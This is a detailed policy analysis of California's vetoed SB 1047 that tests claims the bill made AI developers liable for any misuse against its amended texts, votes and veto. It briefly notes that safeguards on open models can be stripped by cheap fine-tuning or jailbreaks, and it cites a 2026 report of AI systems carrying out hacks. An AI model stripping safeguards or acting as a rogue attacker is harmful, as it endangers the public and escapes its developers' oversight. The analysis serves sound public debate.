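# Claims that California's SB 1047 would make AI developers liable for any misuse of their models, checked against the bill

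## The bill, its main terms and its passage to a veto

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, formally called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it, both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Opponents said the bill would make AI developers liable for any misuse of their models. Wiener said that only the state's Attorney General could sue, and only after a catastrophe.

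The disagreement comes partly from the bill's definitions and partly from its revisions. The legislature printed ten amended versions before the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed and sent to the Governor. The enrolled bill is the version that would have become law, but a claim made in May or July has to be judged against the version in print at the time.

### Which models and which people the bill covered

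The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 1 January 2027, a model was covered if its training both used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps) and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting its numerical weights by training it on more data, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset both compute thresholds by regulation, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

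A "developer" was the person or company that first trained a covered model, or that fine-tuned one past the thresholds. A firm that downloaded a covered model and adapted it for a few thousand dollars was not a developer. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that fine-tuning created obligations only for someone who personally did the whole threshold amount of it. Misuse became the contested point in large part because the company that first trained a model had duties that extended to copies, while the people most likely to misuse a copy had none of a developer's duties.

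The bill called those copies "covered model derivatives". The term applied to an unmodified copy, a copy changed after training by means other than fine-tuning (such as adding new tools), a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations. The fine-tuning item is awkwardly drafted because it adds that the cost must exceed $10 million, and the wording permits two readings. The cost requirement could describe the fine-tuning actually done, which would exclude a copy that a hobbyist fine-tuned for $5,000 to strip out its safeguards, or it could describe only the threshold, which would include that copy. The second reading fits the rest of the definition better, since an unmodified copy costs almost nothing to make and still counts. It also fits the act's closing instruction that courts construe the act liberally, in the full text that LegiPlex's *California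 Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces.

### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and tampering, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's protections, its procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for possible changes after training, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The bill defined "critical harm" as harm from mass-casualty weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct, and other harms of comparable severity. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer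 was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have requested the full one.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, a phrase the bill did not define. It had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives back to those models. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

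The bill also imposed duties that lasted as long as the model stayed in use. The developer had to review its safeguards every year, hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026, and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as theft of the model's weights, a failure of controls, or unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable such a harm. A developer could therefore have to report misuse by an outsider, whether or not the developer was to blame.

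Only some of these duties depended on the developer's control. The shutdown duty covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it excluded copies on other people's machines. The duties to secure derivatives and to report incidents affecting them had the same limit. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could hold developers liable for harm from models "they directly control". That is right about shutdown but too narrow for liability, because a developer could breach the release and safeguard duties through a copy it no longer controlled.

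The bill also included terms that had little to do with liability for misuse. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also protected whistleblowers, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

### The legal terms

Civil liability means that a court can order a person to pay money or change their conduct because of a wrong, without convicting them of a crime. The most common ground is negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, the precautions a reasonable person would have taken, and someone was harmed as a result. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm however careful they were. The phrase "liable for any misuse" suggests something close to strict liability.

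A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a law, whereas damages normally compensate the victim. An injunction, or injunctive relief, is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute; without one, only the officials the statute names can enforce it. SB 1047 named the Attorney General, who could sue for a "violation", meaning a breach of a duty the bill imposed; a harmful event alone did not count as one.

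### From introduction to enrolment

FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site, lists these dates in its action history for the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 20 March; 8, 16 and 30 April; 16 May | Five amended versions in the Senate | |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
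| 5 and 20 June; 3 July; 19 and 22 August | Five amended versions in the Assembly | |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The enrolled bill goes to the Governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

No committee member voted against the bill until July. In the Senate, votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the August amendments had narrowed it. The last round of changes was slight. LegiPlex prints the 22 August version beside the enrolled text, and the definitions match, so claims about the definitions in that version can be checked against the final text. Claims from the spring and early summer need more caution, because three changes relevant to liability came between the early versions and the final one.

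The first change concerned the danger that the bill addressed. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), focused on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had such a capability or might come close to having one, even after later modifications. In its June analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, the privacy committee proposed eliminating the exemption. By 22 August at the latest, "critical harm" had replaced "hazardous capability" in the definitions. This shifted the test from what a model might be able to do to what harm it might cause or materially enable, and how great the risk was. Both tests concerned what might happen, so even under the enrolled bill a developer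 could breach its duties before anyone was harmed.

The standard that developers had to meet changed twice. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an early amendment that replaced the demand that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with a demand for "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. That phrase was still in the bill in July, when the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised it for clients. Wiener's August amendments replaced it throughout with "reasonable care". The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The change shifted the standard from a promise about how the model would turn out to the developer's own conduct. The claim that developers had to vouch for their models' safety therefore had better support in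 the text in July than in September.

Amendments in August also limited what the Attorney General could do before any harm occurred. According to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, the earlier bill had exposed developers to lawsuits over poor security practices before any security event. The enrolled bill allowed a civil penalty for breach of a developer's safety duties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This threshold is well below critical harm, so "only after a catastrophe" is a doubtful summary. The limit also did not apply to injunctions, which the bill allowed without any condition of harm.

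### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation behind them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading and could keep pace with the technology, and he worried about curtailing innovation.

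Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

The California State Senate's official file, *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), lists the veto message with the question of whether the bill should become law despite the Governor's objections, and gives the required vote as 27. The bill had won 30 votes in the Senate a month earlier, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were short of the two-thirds needed for an override, and the veto stood.

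Newsom did not give liability for misuse as a reason for the veto. He did not write that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and he did not discuss the Attorney General's powers or the standard of care. His closest remark called for penalties, saying that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Opponents' warnings about liability may have contributed to his worry about innovation, but he did not connect the two. The veto is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that the bill made developers liable for any misuse.

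## The claim that developers would answer for any misuse

Opponents were making the claim by May 2024. In a coalition letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned that developers "may be held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control". SIIA complained that the bill ignored the "AI value chain", meaning the businesses that adapt a model or build products on it. The wording grew stronger over the summer, and by early August a member of Congress and one of the best-known AI researchers had published versions of the claim.

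The claim combines several assertions that opponents often made together: that developers would be liable for harm of any size, for what other people did with a model, for what people did with modified copies, and for uses nobody had foreseen. Each could be true without the others. For instance, a law could make a developer pay for a stranger's act, but only if the damage passed $500 million or the developer had been careless.

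### What opponents said

The broadest version of this claim came from Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), he said the bill held developers responsible for "any misuse of their models", even misuse by someone who had fine-tuned or modified the model. He compared this to making a carmaker pay for every crash in which the driver had altered the vehicle. He also said developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for the hazardous capabilities the bill listed, which they could not do because it meant proving a negative.

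Midha's comparison assumes a carmaker that has done nothing wrong. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, quotes Ahmed Banafa of San José State University, who used cars to make the opposite point, that the manufacturer is responsible if the seat belts fail. Midha's comparison applies only if the bill ignored whether the developer had failed at something. But he wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse models, so he would presumably have opposed even narrow liability for developers.

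Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, took a similar position in an open letter that about 140 AI start-ups signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes its view that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Y Combinator wrote that developers often could not predict every application of their models, and that liability for "unintended misuse" could discourage investment in research. It also objected to the compute threshold, the shutdown requirement and vague terms, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

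Y Combinator also wrote that a perjury penalty in the bill meant developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that a wrong prediction made in good faith does not qualify. He was right under the ordinary meaning of perjury, which does not cover a mere failure to anticipate misuse.

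Other groups described the bill as demanding a guarantee. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training began, and could face liability "for actions beyond their control". The letter based this on the limited duty exemption, but developers did not have to claim that exemption and could instead train a model under the bill's full duties. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected that certification covered harm caused by "any user of any app built using that model". a16z likewise said that developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm. Garrison Lovely's *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) answered by quoting the bill then in print, which said that reasonable assurance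 "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". "Guarantee" was therefore an overstatement even before the August amendments softened the standard.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, brought the claim to a wider audience in Fortune. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...*, Li (2024) wrote that in the event of misuse the bill "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer". She did not limit this to developers who were at fault. She added that no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every use of a model, although few new coders or entrepreneurs spend $100 million on training a model.

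The next day Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill would make the original developer "liable for a party misusing their technology downstream" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said developers would respond by no longer releasing open-source models.

Li and Lofgren also complained that the bill did nothing about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Making a deepfake of someone without their consent clearly misuses a model, so by each writer's own account the bill did not address all misuse, and her statement about misuse cannot be literally true. Both were probably writing loosely about the kinds of misuse the bill covered.

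In *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, the California Chamber of Commerce warned of "liability for failing to foresee and block any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm, even if a third party "jailbreaks" the model, meaning gets around its safeguards. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) objected to rules against "any kind of foreseeable harm", including harm that did not result directly from the model. This objection covered a broader range of causes than the Chamber's warning, but the word "foreseeable" excludes the unforeseeable uses that most worried the Chamber.

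Carlos Gaitan, the chief executive of Benchmark Labs, a San Diego company that makes AI weather forecasts, gave the example of an arsonist using one of his forecasts to start a fire. "I would be liable for that", he said in remarks that GovTech reprinted. He accepted that the bill did not cover his company but feared that it might as his models grew. In his example, though, the forecast works as intended and he has not been careless, so he would be liable only under a law that imposed liability regardless of fault.

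Meta's language was more restrained. The company lets others download and adapt its Llama models for free, so it had a direct interest in how the bill treated copies. In a five-page letter to Wiener in the summer of 2024, Meta vice president Rob Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", according to GovTech. The San Francisco Chronicle paraphrased the concern as Meta potentially being "on the hook" for other people's uses.

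Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mostly predicted the bill's effects. In June he asked whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", as Lovely reports. On 12 July he praised the AI researcher Andrew Ng's argument against the bill and wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. By September, according to VentureBeat, he was arguing with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton over whether fears of severe AI risks were premature. He did not specify in these remarks who would be liable for what, so they cannot be checked directly against the bill's text.

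### Dates, versions and the missing threshold

The table compares the statements that describe the liability most directly with the version of the bill in print at the time.

| Statement | Date (2024) | Version in print | Liability for | Size of harm given with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midha | 19 June | 5 June | Any misuse, including of modified copies | No |
| Y Combinator, in Silicon Republic | By 24 June | 5 or 20 June | Misuse that the developer did not intend | No |
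| Coalition letter, R Street Institute | Probably June | Probably 5 June | Actions beyond the developer's control | No |
| Li | 6 August | 3 July | Misuse by others | No |
| Lofgren, House Science Committee Democrats | 7 August | 3 July | Downstream misuse by others | No, but "critical harm" appears elsewhere in the letter |
| CalChamber | 7 August | 3 July | Failing to foresee and block harmful uses | No |

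None of these statements mentions how large the harm had to be. Even the early versions of the bill had a threshold for harm, so the lack of one cannot explain the omission. Opponents could make their case with the threshold included, as Ng did in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*. Arguing against the older "hazardous capability" wording, he wrote that developers might be liable if someone used their models to do something that "exceeds the bill's definition of harm". The omission misled readers most in Li's article, because she mentioned that the bill covered models costing $100 million to train but not how large a disaster had to be.

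All six statements came before August, when the bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The bill had already replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm", probably on 20 June. Midha attacked "hazardous capabilities" in June, but Wiener was using "critical harm" by 1 July, and Lofgren quoted the phrase in August.

The Chamber's account was partly out of date. On 7 August it still described developers making "a positive safety determination" before training, although the April text had a limited duty exemption instead. Its complaint that the bill focused "almost exclusively on developer liability" repeats a line from the May coalition letter nearly word for word.

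Although several prominent people made the claim, their statements repeat wording and do not amount to several independent readings of the bill. The Chamber was reporting Li's article with approval, and a16z had recently backed Li's start-up, according to Lovely. Neither fact shows that the claim was wrong.

### The case for the claim

Opponents had good reason to worry about whether developers could foresee harm. People use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never tested, and testing methods were immature. Lofgren pointed out that standardised evaluations for critical harm did not yet exist, and that the bill relied on guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had still to write. A developer could test a model carefully, release it, and then, after a disaster, face a court that had to decide whether some other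 test would have revealed the danger. This is a serious objection to how predictable liability would have been, but it does not show that developers would have been liable for every unforeseen use, since a developer can give reasonable assurance, or take reasonable care, without anticipating everything.

The problem is harder with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model once a third party has downloaded it. The Alliance was objecting to the shutdown duty, which in the enrolled bill did not cover copies downloaded by third parties.

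However, losing control of a model also makes misuse harder to prevent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block a user or repair a weak safeguard. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer, and the person who has the copy can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, argued in a letter of 8 August that responsibility should be "tailored and proportionate" to what developers and deployers could each do to cause or prevent harm. On that principle, someone who removes a safeguard should bear more responsibility than the company that installed it.

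The counter-argument is that the developer has full control until release. It knows it cannot take the weights back once they are published, and it can decide not to publish them. A duty that applies before release requires the developer to consider what strangers are likely to do, but not to control them.

The bill's text gave opponents some support on this point, because the safeguard and release duties had no such limit. Midha therefore had a basis for mentioning modified copies, though that doesn't settle how much modification a developer had to answer for.

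Even narrow liability can deter a company from releasing a model's weights. A company that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from most of the people who download them. If one of those people could expose it to a very large claim, the company may prefer to keep the weights private, even if a disaster is unlikely. This would affect smaller companies most. Lofgren wrote that they had access to advanced models because bigger companies had released them, and Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* notes that many start-ups cannot afford to train their own from scratch.

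As evidence that companies hold models back, Lofgren cited Meta's decision in July 2024 to withhold advanced multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, from Europe because of the rules there. The example shows that a large developer will withhold a product because of regulation. It is weaker evidence about SB 1047, because the European rules were different and Meta would find it much harder to stay out of California, where it is based.

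Whether this deterrence counts against the bill depends on how dangerous the withheld models would have been. Supporters wanted developers to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Lofgren allowed that the risks of open release might justify the precaution, but she thought current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. Her argument would apply just as well if developers were liable only for catastrophes and not for any misuse, since a rare but enormous liability is the kind most likely to deter a company from releasing a model for free.

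### After the veto

The claim appeared again in 2025 in a changed form. A news interview with Wiener, apparently first published by TechCrunch, described SB 1047 as a bill that would have made companies liable for "any harms caused by their AI models". This wording replaces "misuse" with "harms", so it no longer refers to the people who use a model. It also leaves out the size of the harm and any failure by the developer. The claim had earlier appeared in opponents' letters, but here it was background in an interview with the bill's author, so readers had less reason to treat it as one side's argument.

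Other descriptions of the bill from after the veto did not repeat this claim. In a later analysis, the California Assembly summarised SB 1047 as requiring measures such as risk assessments, reasonable safeguards and outside audits, and banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes SB 1047 only as a bill "to regulate advanced AI models". The article is less reliable on the veto, which it attributes to the technology industry's objections. Newsom did not give that reason in his veto message.

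Coverage of SB 53, the AI safety law that Wiener wrote next and Newsom signed in September 2025, continued to mention liability but did not always explain its scope. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, compared SB 53 with New York's bill under a headline about California having traded away "safety and liability provisions". On this evidence, liability for "any harms" was an occasional shorthand for SB 1047 rather than the standard description.

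By September 2026 the bill was back in the news because of hacks by AI systems, a different problem from misuse by customers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) contrasted the vetoed bill with the narrower SB 53, which did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Wiener called that a mistake.

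## The narrower readings of the bill's supporters and some critics

Wiener and other supporters argued in response that the bill affected only developers who were careless about catastrophic risks, and that only the state could sue them. They did not generally deny that a developer could be liable for what someone else did with its model. Some of the bill's opponents accepted these limits but objected on other grounds.

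### Wiener's letters

The day before the Senate passed the bill, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the bill did not allow private lawsuits against developers. He said he had rejected several harsher ideas that major voices in AI had promoted, including automatic liability for damage and a right for any member of the public to sue. Automatic liability is close to strict liability, so Wiener was rejecting the rule that opponents' broadest statements described.

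According to Wiener, the Attorney General could still seek damages on the public's behalf if a model caused catastrophic harm and the developer had not taken reasonable precautions. The office could also seek civil penalties, which he called "extremely modest" except for repeated, flagrant and malicious behaviour. It could stop a company from developing or releasing a model if it proved that the company's behaviour posed an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener expected the office to use these powers sparingly because it has limited resources, but a future Attorney General might have been more aggressive.

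Wiener also wrote that the bill focused on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as Google. Helping someone design a new biological weapon would count, but repeating bomb-making instructions from the internet would not. He wrote that a developer whose tests showed no extremely hazardous capabilities would be "in the clear". He did not explain what would happen if a poor test missed such a capability, which was the case that most worried developers.

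In his May and July letters, Wiener compared the bill with tort law, under which people can sue those who have injured them. California's Civil Code already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, physical harm or property damage, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed that code section as existing law in its April analysis. Wiener wrote that under this rule anyone can try to sue over harm of any scale from a model of any size. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and, in his account, only catastrophes. He therefore called the liability the bill created "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law" in his July *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

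SB 1047 was narrower than tort law in the models, harms and plaintiffs it covered. But it would have left tort law in place, as Wiener acknowledged when he wrote that existing liability applied "with or without SB 1047". A developer would have faced the Attorney General as well as any injured people, so the bill could still have added to a developer's total exposure. Wiener also described tort law on AI as "new and unsettled" and said that a developer "may or may not" be found liable, so being able to sue under tort law does not mean that a plaintiff would be likely to win.

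In July, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to test a model or reduce its risks and a catastrophe followed. That account left out the orders to stop a release that he had described in May.

Senator Scott Wiener's office had once promoted liability as a benefit, promising "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks" under SB 294, the outline that preceded SB 1047, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. When Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 in 2025, he ended a social media message with "No liability", in contrast with SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* draws the same contrast. His letters are therefore best read as claiming that the liability was narrow, not that it was trivial.

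#### Modified copies and the reply to Lofgren

At a public meeting before the June amendments, Wiener said that developers would not be liable for the effects of a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He promised amendments to make this clear. The bill's text at the time gave his claim little support. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that under the 16 May version, a developer could alter another company's model indefinitely without liability passing to that developer.

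By late August, supporters could point to a definite limit on the original developer's responsibility. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that responsibility for safety passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. This implies that the original developer remained responsible for copies that people modified for less. According to Brookings, removing the safeguards from leading open models of the time cost less than $2.50 and took 45 minutes. Midha was therefore partly right about modified copies, even on the supporters' own account.

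In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August under seven headings. None addressed her sentence about holding the original developer liable for downstream misuse, although he corrected her statement about shutdown in the same paragraph of her letter. His silence was not an admission, as he may have thought his earlier letters covered the point, or found the sentence too close to the truth to call false.

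Wiener did respond to her complaint that the bill failed to address deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination, listing nine other California bills on such problems. One would let people sue over unauthorised digital replicas of the dead, and another would require large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The list supports the narrower reading of SB 1047 because it shows that Wiener expected other laws to deal with more ordinary misuse.

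### Marcus, Bengio and Brookings

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, gave Li the most direct answer. He quoted her statement that the bill held the original developer liable and replied that developers did not have to predict every use of a model. He wrote that the bill focused on harms such as mass casualties and large-scale cyberattacks, and that even then it required only "reasonable safeguards". This answers Li well on the size of the harm and the care the developer owed, but Marcus did not dispute that the original developer could be liable alongside the person who misused the model. He also made the standard sound slightly weaker than it was, since the version then in print still required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk.

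Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, signed a letter with Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell that called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation (Pillay and Booth, 2024). He then answered Li on 15 August in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He wrote that the claim the bill would punish developers and stifle innovation "does not hold up to scrutiny", and he compared the bill to safety rules for cars, appliances and buildings. He did not examine when a developer would be liable for misuse. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the article, so it is not an independent check on Wiener's account.

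Bengio described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images, in breach of the developer's terms, and pointed out that nobody could recall it. He wrote that developers of much more advanced models would have to do more than ban illegal activity in their terms of service to comply with SB 1047. He thus expected the bill to make developers deal with misuse before release, and he saw this as a reason to support it.

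The Brookings article, published two days before the veto, examined four claims by opponents. None of them was that developers would be liable for any misuse of their models.

| Claim | Brookings' judgement |
|---|---|
| Developers had to prove or guarantee that no possible use would cause a catastrophe | False, because "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty |
| Developers could go to jail for mistakes about safety | False, because perjury requires a wilful statement that the speaker knows to be untrue |
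| The shutdown duty would kill open-source AI | Ambiguous, because the June text limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control but set no such limit for "a covered model" |
| The bill applied directly to start-ups, small businesses and academics | False, because only developers who used enormous and costly computing power had duties |

The judgements on guarantees and perjury bear most directly on liability for misuse. If they are right, an honest mistake was not a crime, and harm alone did not prove that a developer had failed to meet the required standard. They do not settle whether a careless developer could be liable for what a third party did with its model. Brookings also suggested that false claims about guarantees had contributed to the change to "reasonable care". It thought the change probably made the safety standard less rigorous but the law more predictable, since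 courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

Brookings came closest to addressing misuse in its discussion of open models. It accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, without restriction, failed to meet the standard of reasonable care. It thought a jury might well find this, given how easily people can remove safeguards. But it added that this effect mattered only to the extent that tort law did not already impose a similar standard.

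Brookings overstated how much the August amendments narrowed the bill. It wrote in its summary that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but the enrolled bill placed no such condition on injunctions.

### Critics who accepted the limits

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, was clearer than most opponents about the size of the harm. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, he gave $500 million in damage as an example of what might make a developer liable. He objected that no builder could ensure that nobody would use a model to cause such damage. He compared models to electric motors, which are used in blenders and dialysis machines but also in guided bombs. If motor makers were liable whenever someone used a motor harmfully, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be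 useful. He concluded that legislators should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

Technical evidence supported Ng's premise that developers cannot rule out misuse. There was no known defence against fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training, and attackers could get harmful answers even from closed models. But this evidence does not show that the bill required developers to rule out misuse, and Ng's hypothetical law on motors makes no allowance for a manufacturer that took care.

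The same evidence supports a more serious objection. As Brookings recognised, a jury might decide that reasonable care meant not releasing a dangerous model openly. Ng thought that having fewer open models would be too great a loss, because beneficial uses vastly outnumber harmful ones and open models help researchers find and fix safety problems.

After the Assembly passed the bill, Ng wrote in TIME that some amendments had made it "less bad", citing the removal of criminal perjury and the new dollar thresholds as examples. He still argued that no provider could guarantee that its model would not be used for nefarious purposes. He did not mention the change to "reasonable care", the amendment most relevant to that argument.

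At Wiener's public meeting, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor of the bill, responded to the proposal to regulate only applications, Transformer reported. He pointed out that the catastrophic acts in question were already illegal. He argued that one more prohibition would not deter a terrorist group, so the law had to act earlier, on the companies building the models.

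Andreessen Horowitz (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that because federal law already criminalised weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, the bill would add little except burdens. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made the argument in a letter of 2 August replying to Wiener's July letter.

Ramaswamy argued that the bill created new civil liability, but he did not repeat Midha's claim that developers would be responsible for any misuse. He pointed first to the bill's duties, such as the safety protocol and outside audits, which developers would have to meet without standard measures of AI safety. Ordinary negligence law requires reasonable care but does not prescribe a programme of this kind. He added that contracts between developers and users already limited many tort claims.

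Ramaswamy also called the bill's penalties "massive". The Attorney General could seek 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that used $100 million of computing. These penalties are large for a paperwork failure but small compared with a $500 million disaster. A court could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, and start-ups that had built products on it would lose access even if they had done nothing wrong.

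His best point was that SB 1047 imposed duties on developers that never released a model, whereas even strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. A developer could therefore break the law without anyone misusing its model. This objection could be correct even if the claim about liability for any misuse was false. It is also compatible with much of what Wiener wrote, since a new liability can be narrow.

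Ramaswamy's claim in the letter that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" is more doubtful. Brookings traced it to a misreading of the definition of "developer". He had some basis for it, because the bill's definition of a fine-tuned covered model at the time had a computing threshold but no dollar threshold. The legislature added a $10 million threshold later that month.

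### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- **Which harms counted?** Midha and Li gave no minimum, while Wiener, Marcus and Ng all described very large harms.
- **What did the model have to contribute?** Supporters said least about this. Wiener's May letter refers to a model that "causes" catastrophic harm, but the July version of the bill also covered "enabling" it, which is the more likely role for a model that someone else misuses.
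- **What did the developer have to have done wrong?** Ng wrote as though the bill required a guarantee, and Wiener wrote that it required reasonable steps. Ramaswamy thought the duties themselves were the problem, whether or not any harm followed.
- **Who could sue, and for what?** Wiener relied on the Attorney General being the only plaintiff. Ramaswamy was more concerned about the penalties and shutdown orders that this one plaintiff could seek.

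## Which harms counted as critical harm

Most of a developer's duties concerned the risk of critical harm, not misuse in general, so the definition of that term largely determines how much misuse the bill covered. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, section 22602(g)(1) lists four kinds of critical harm, lettered (A) to (D), each of which a covered model or a derivative must have caused or materially enabled. The section excludes some harms, such as those from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Civil penalties had a separate and lower threshold of harm, so liability did not depend only on this definition.

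### Limb (A): weapons

Limb (A) applies when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and mass casualties follow. Property damage alone is not enough, however large, because limb (A) has no dollar figure. If someone built a radiological device with a model's help and contaminated a port, and the clean-up cost $2 billion but few people were hurt, limb (A) would not apply, although limb (D) might. Limb (A) also would not apply if the police seized the weapon before anyone used it.

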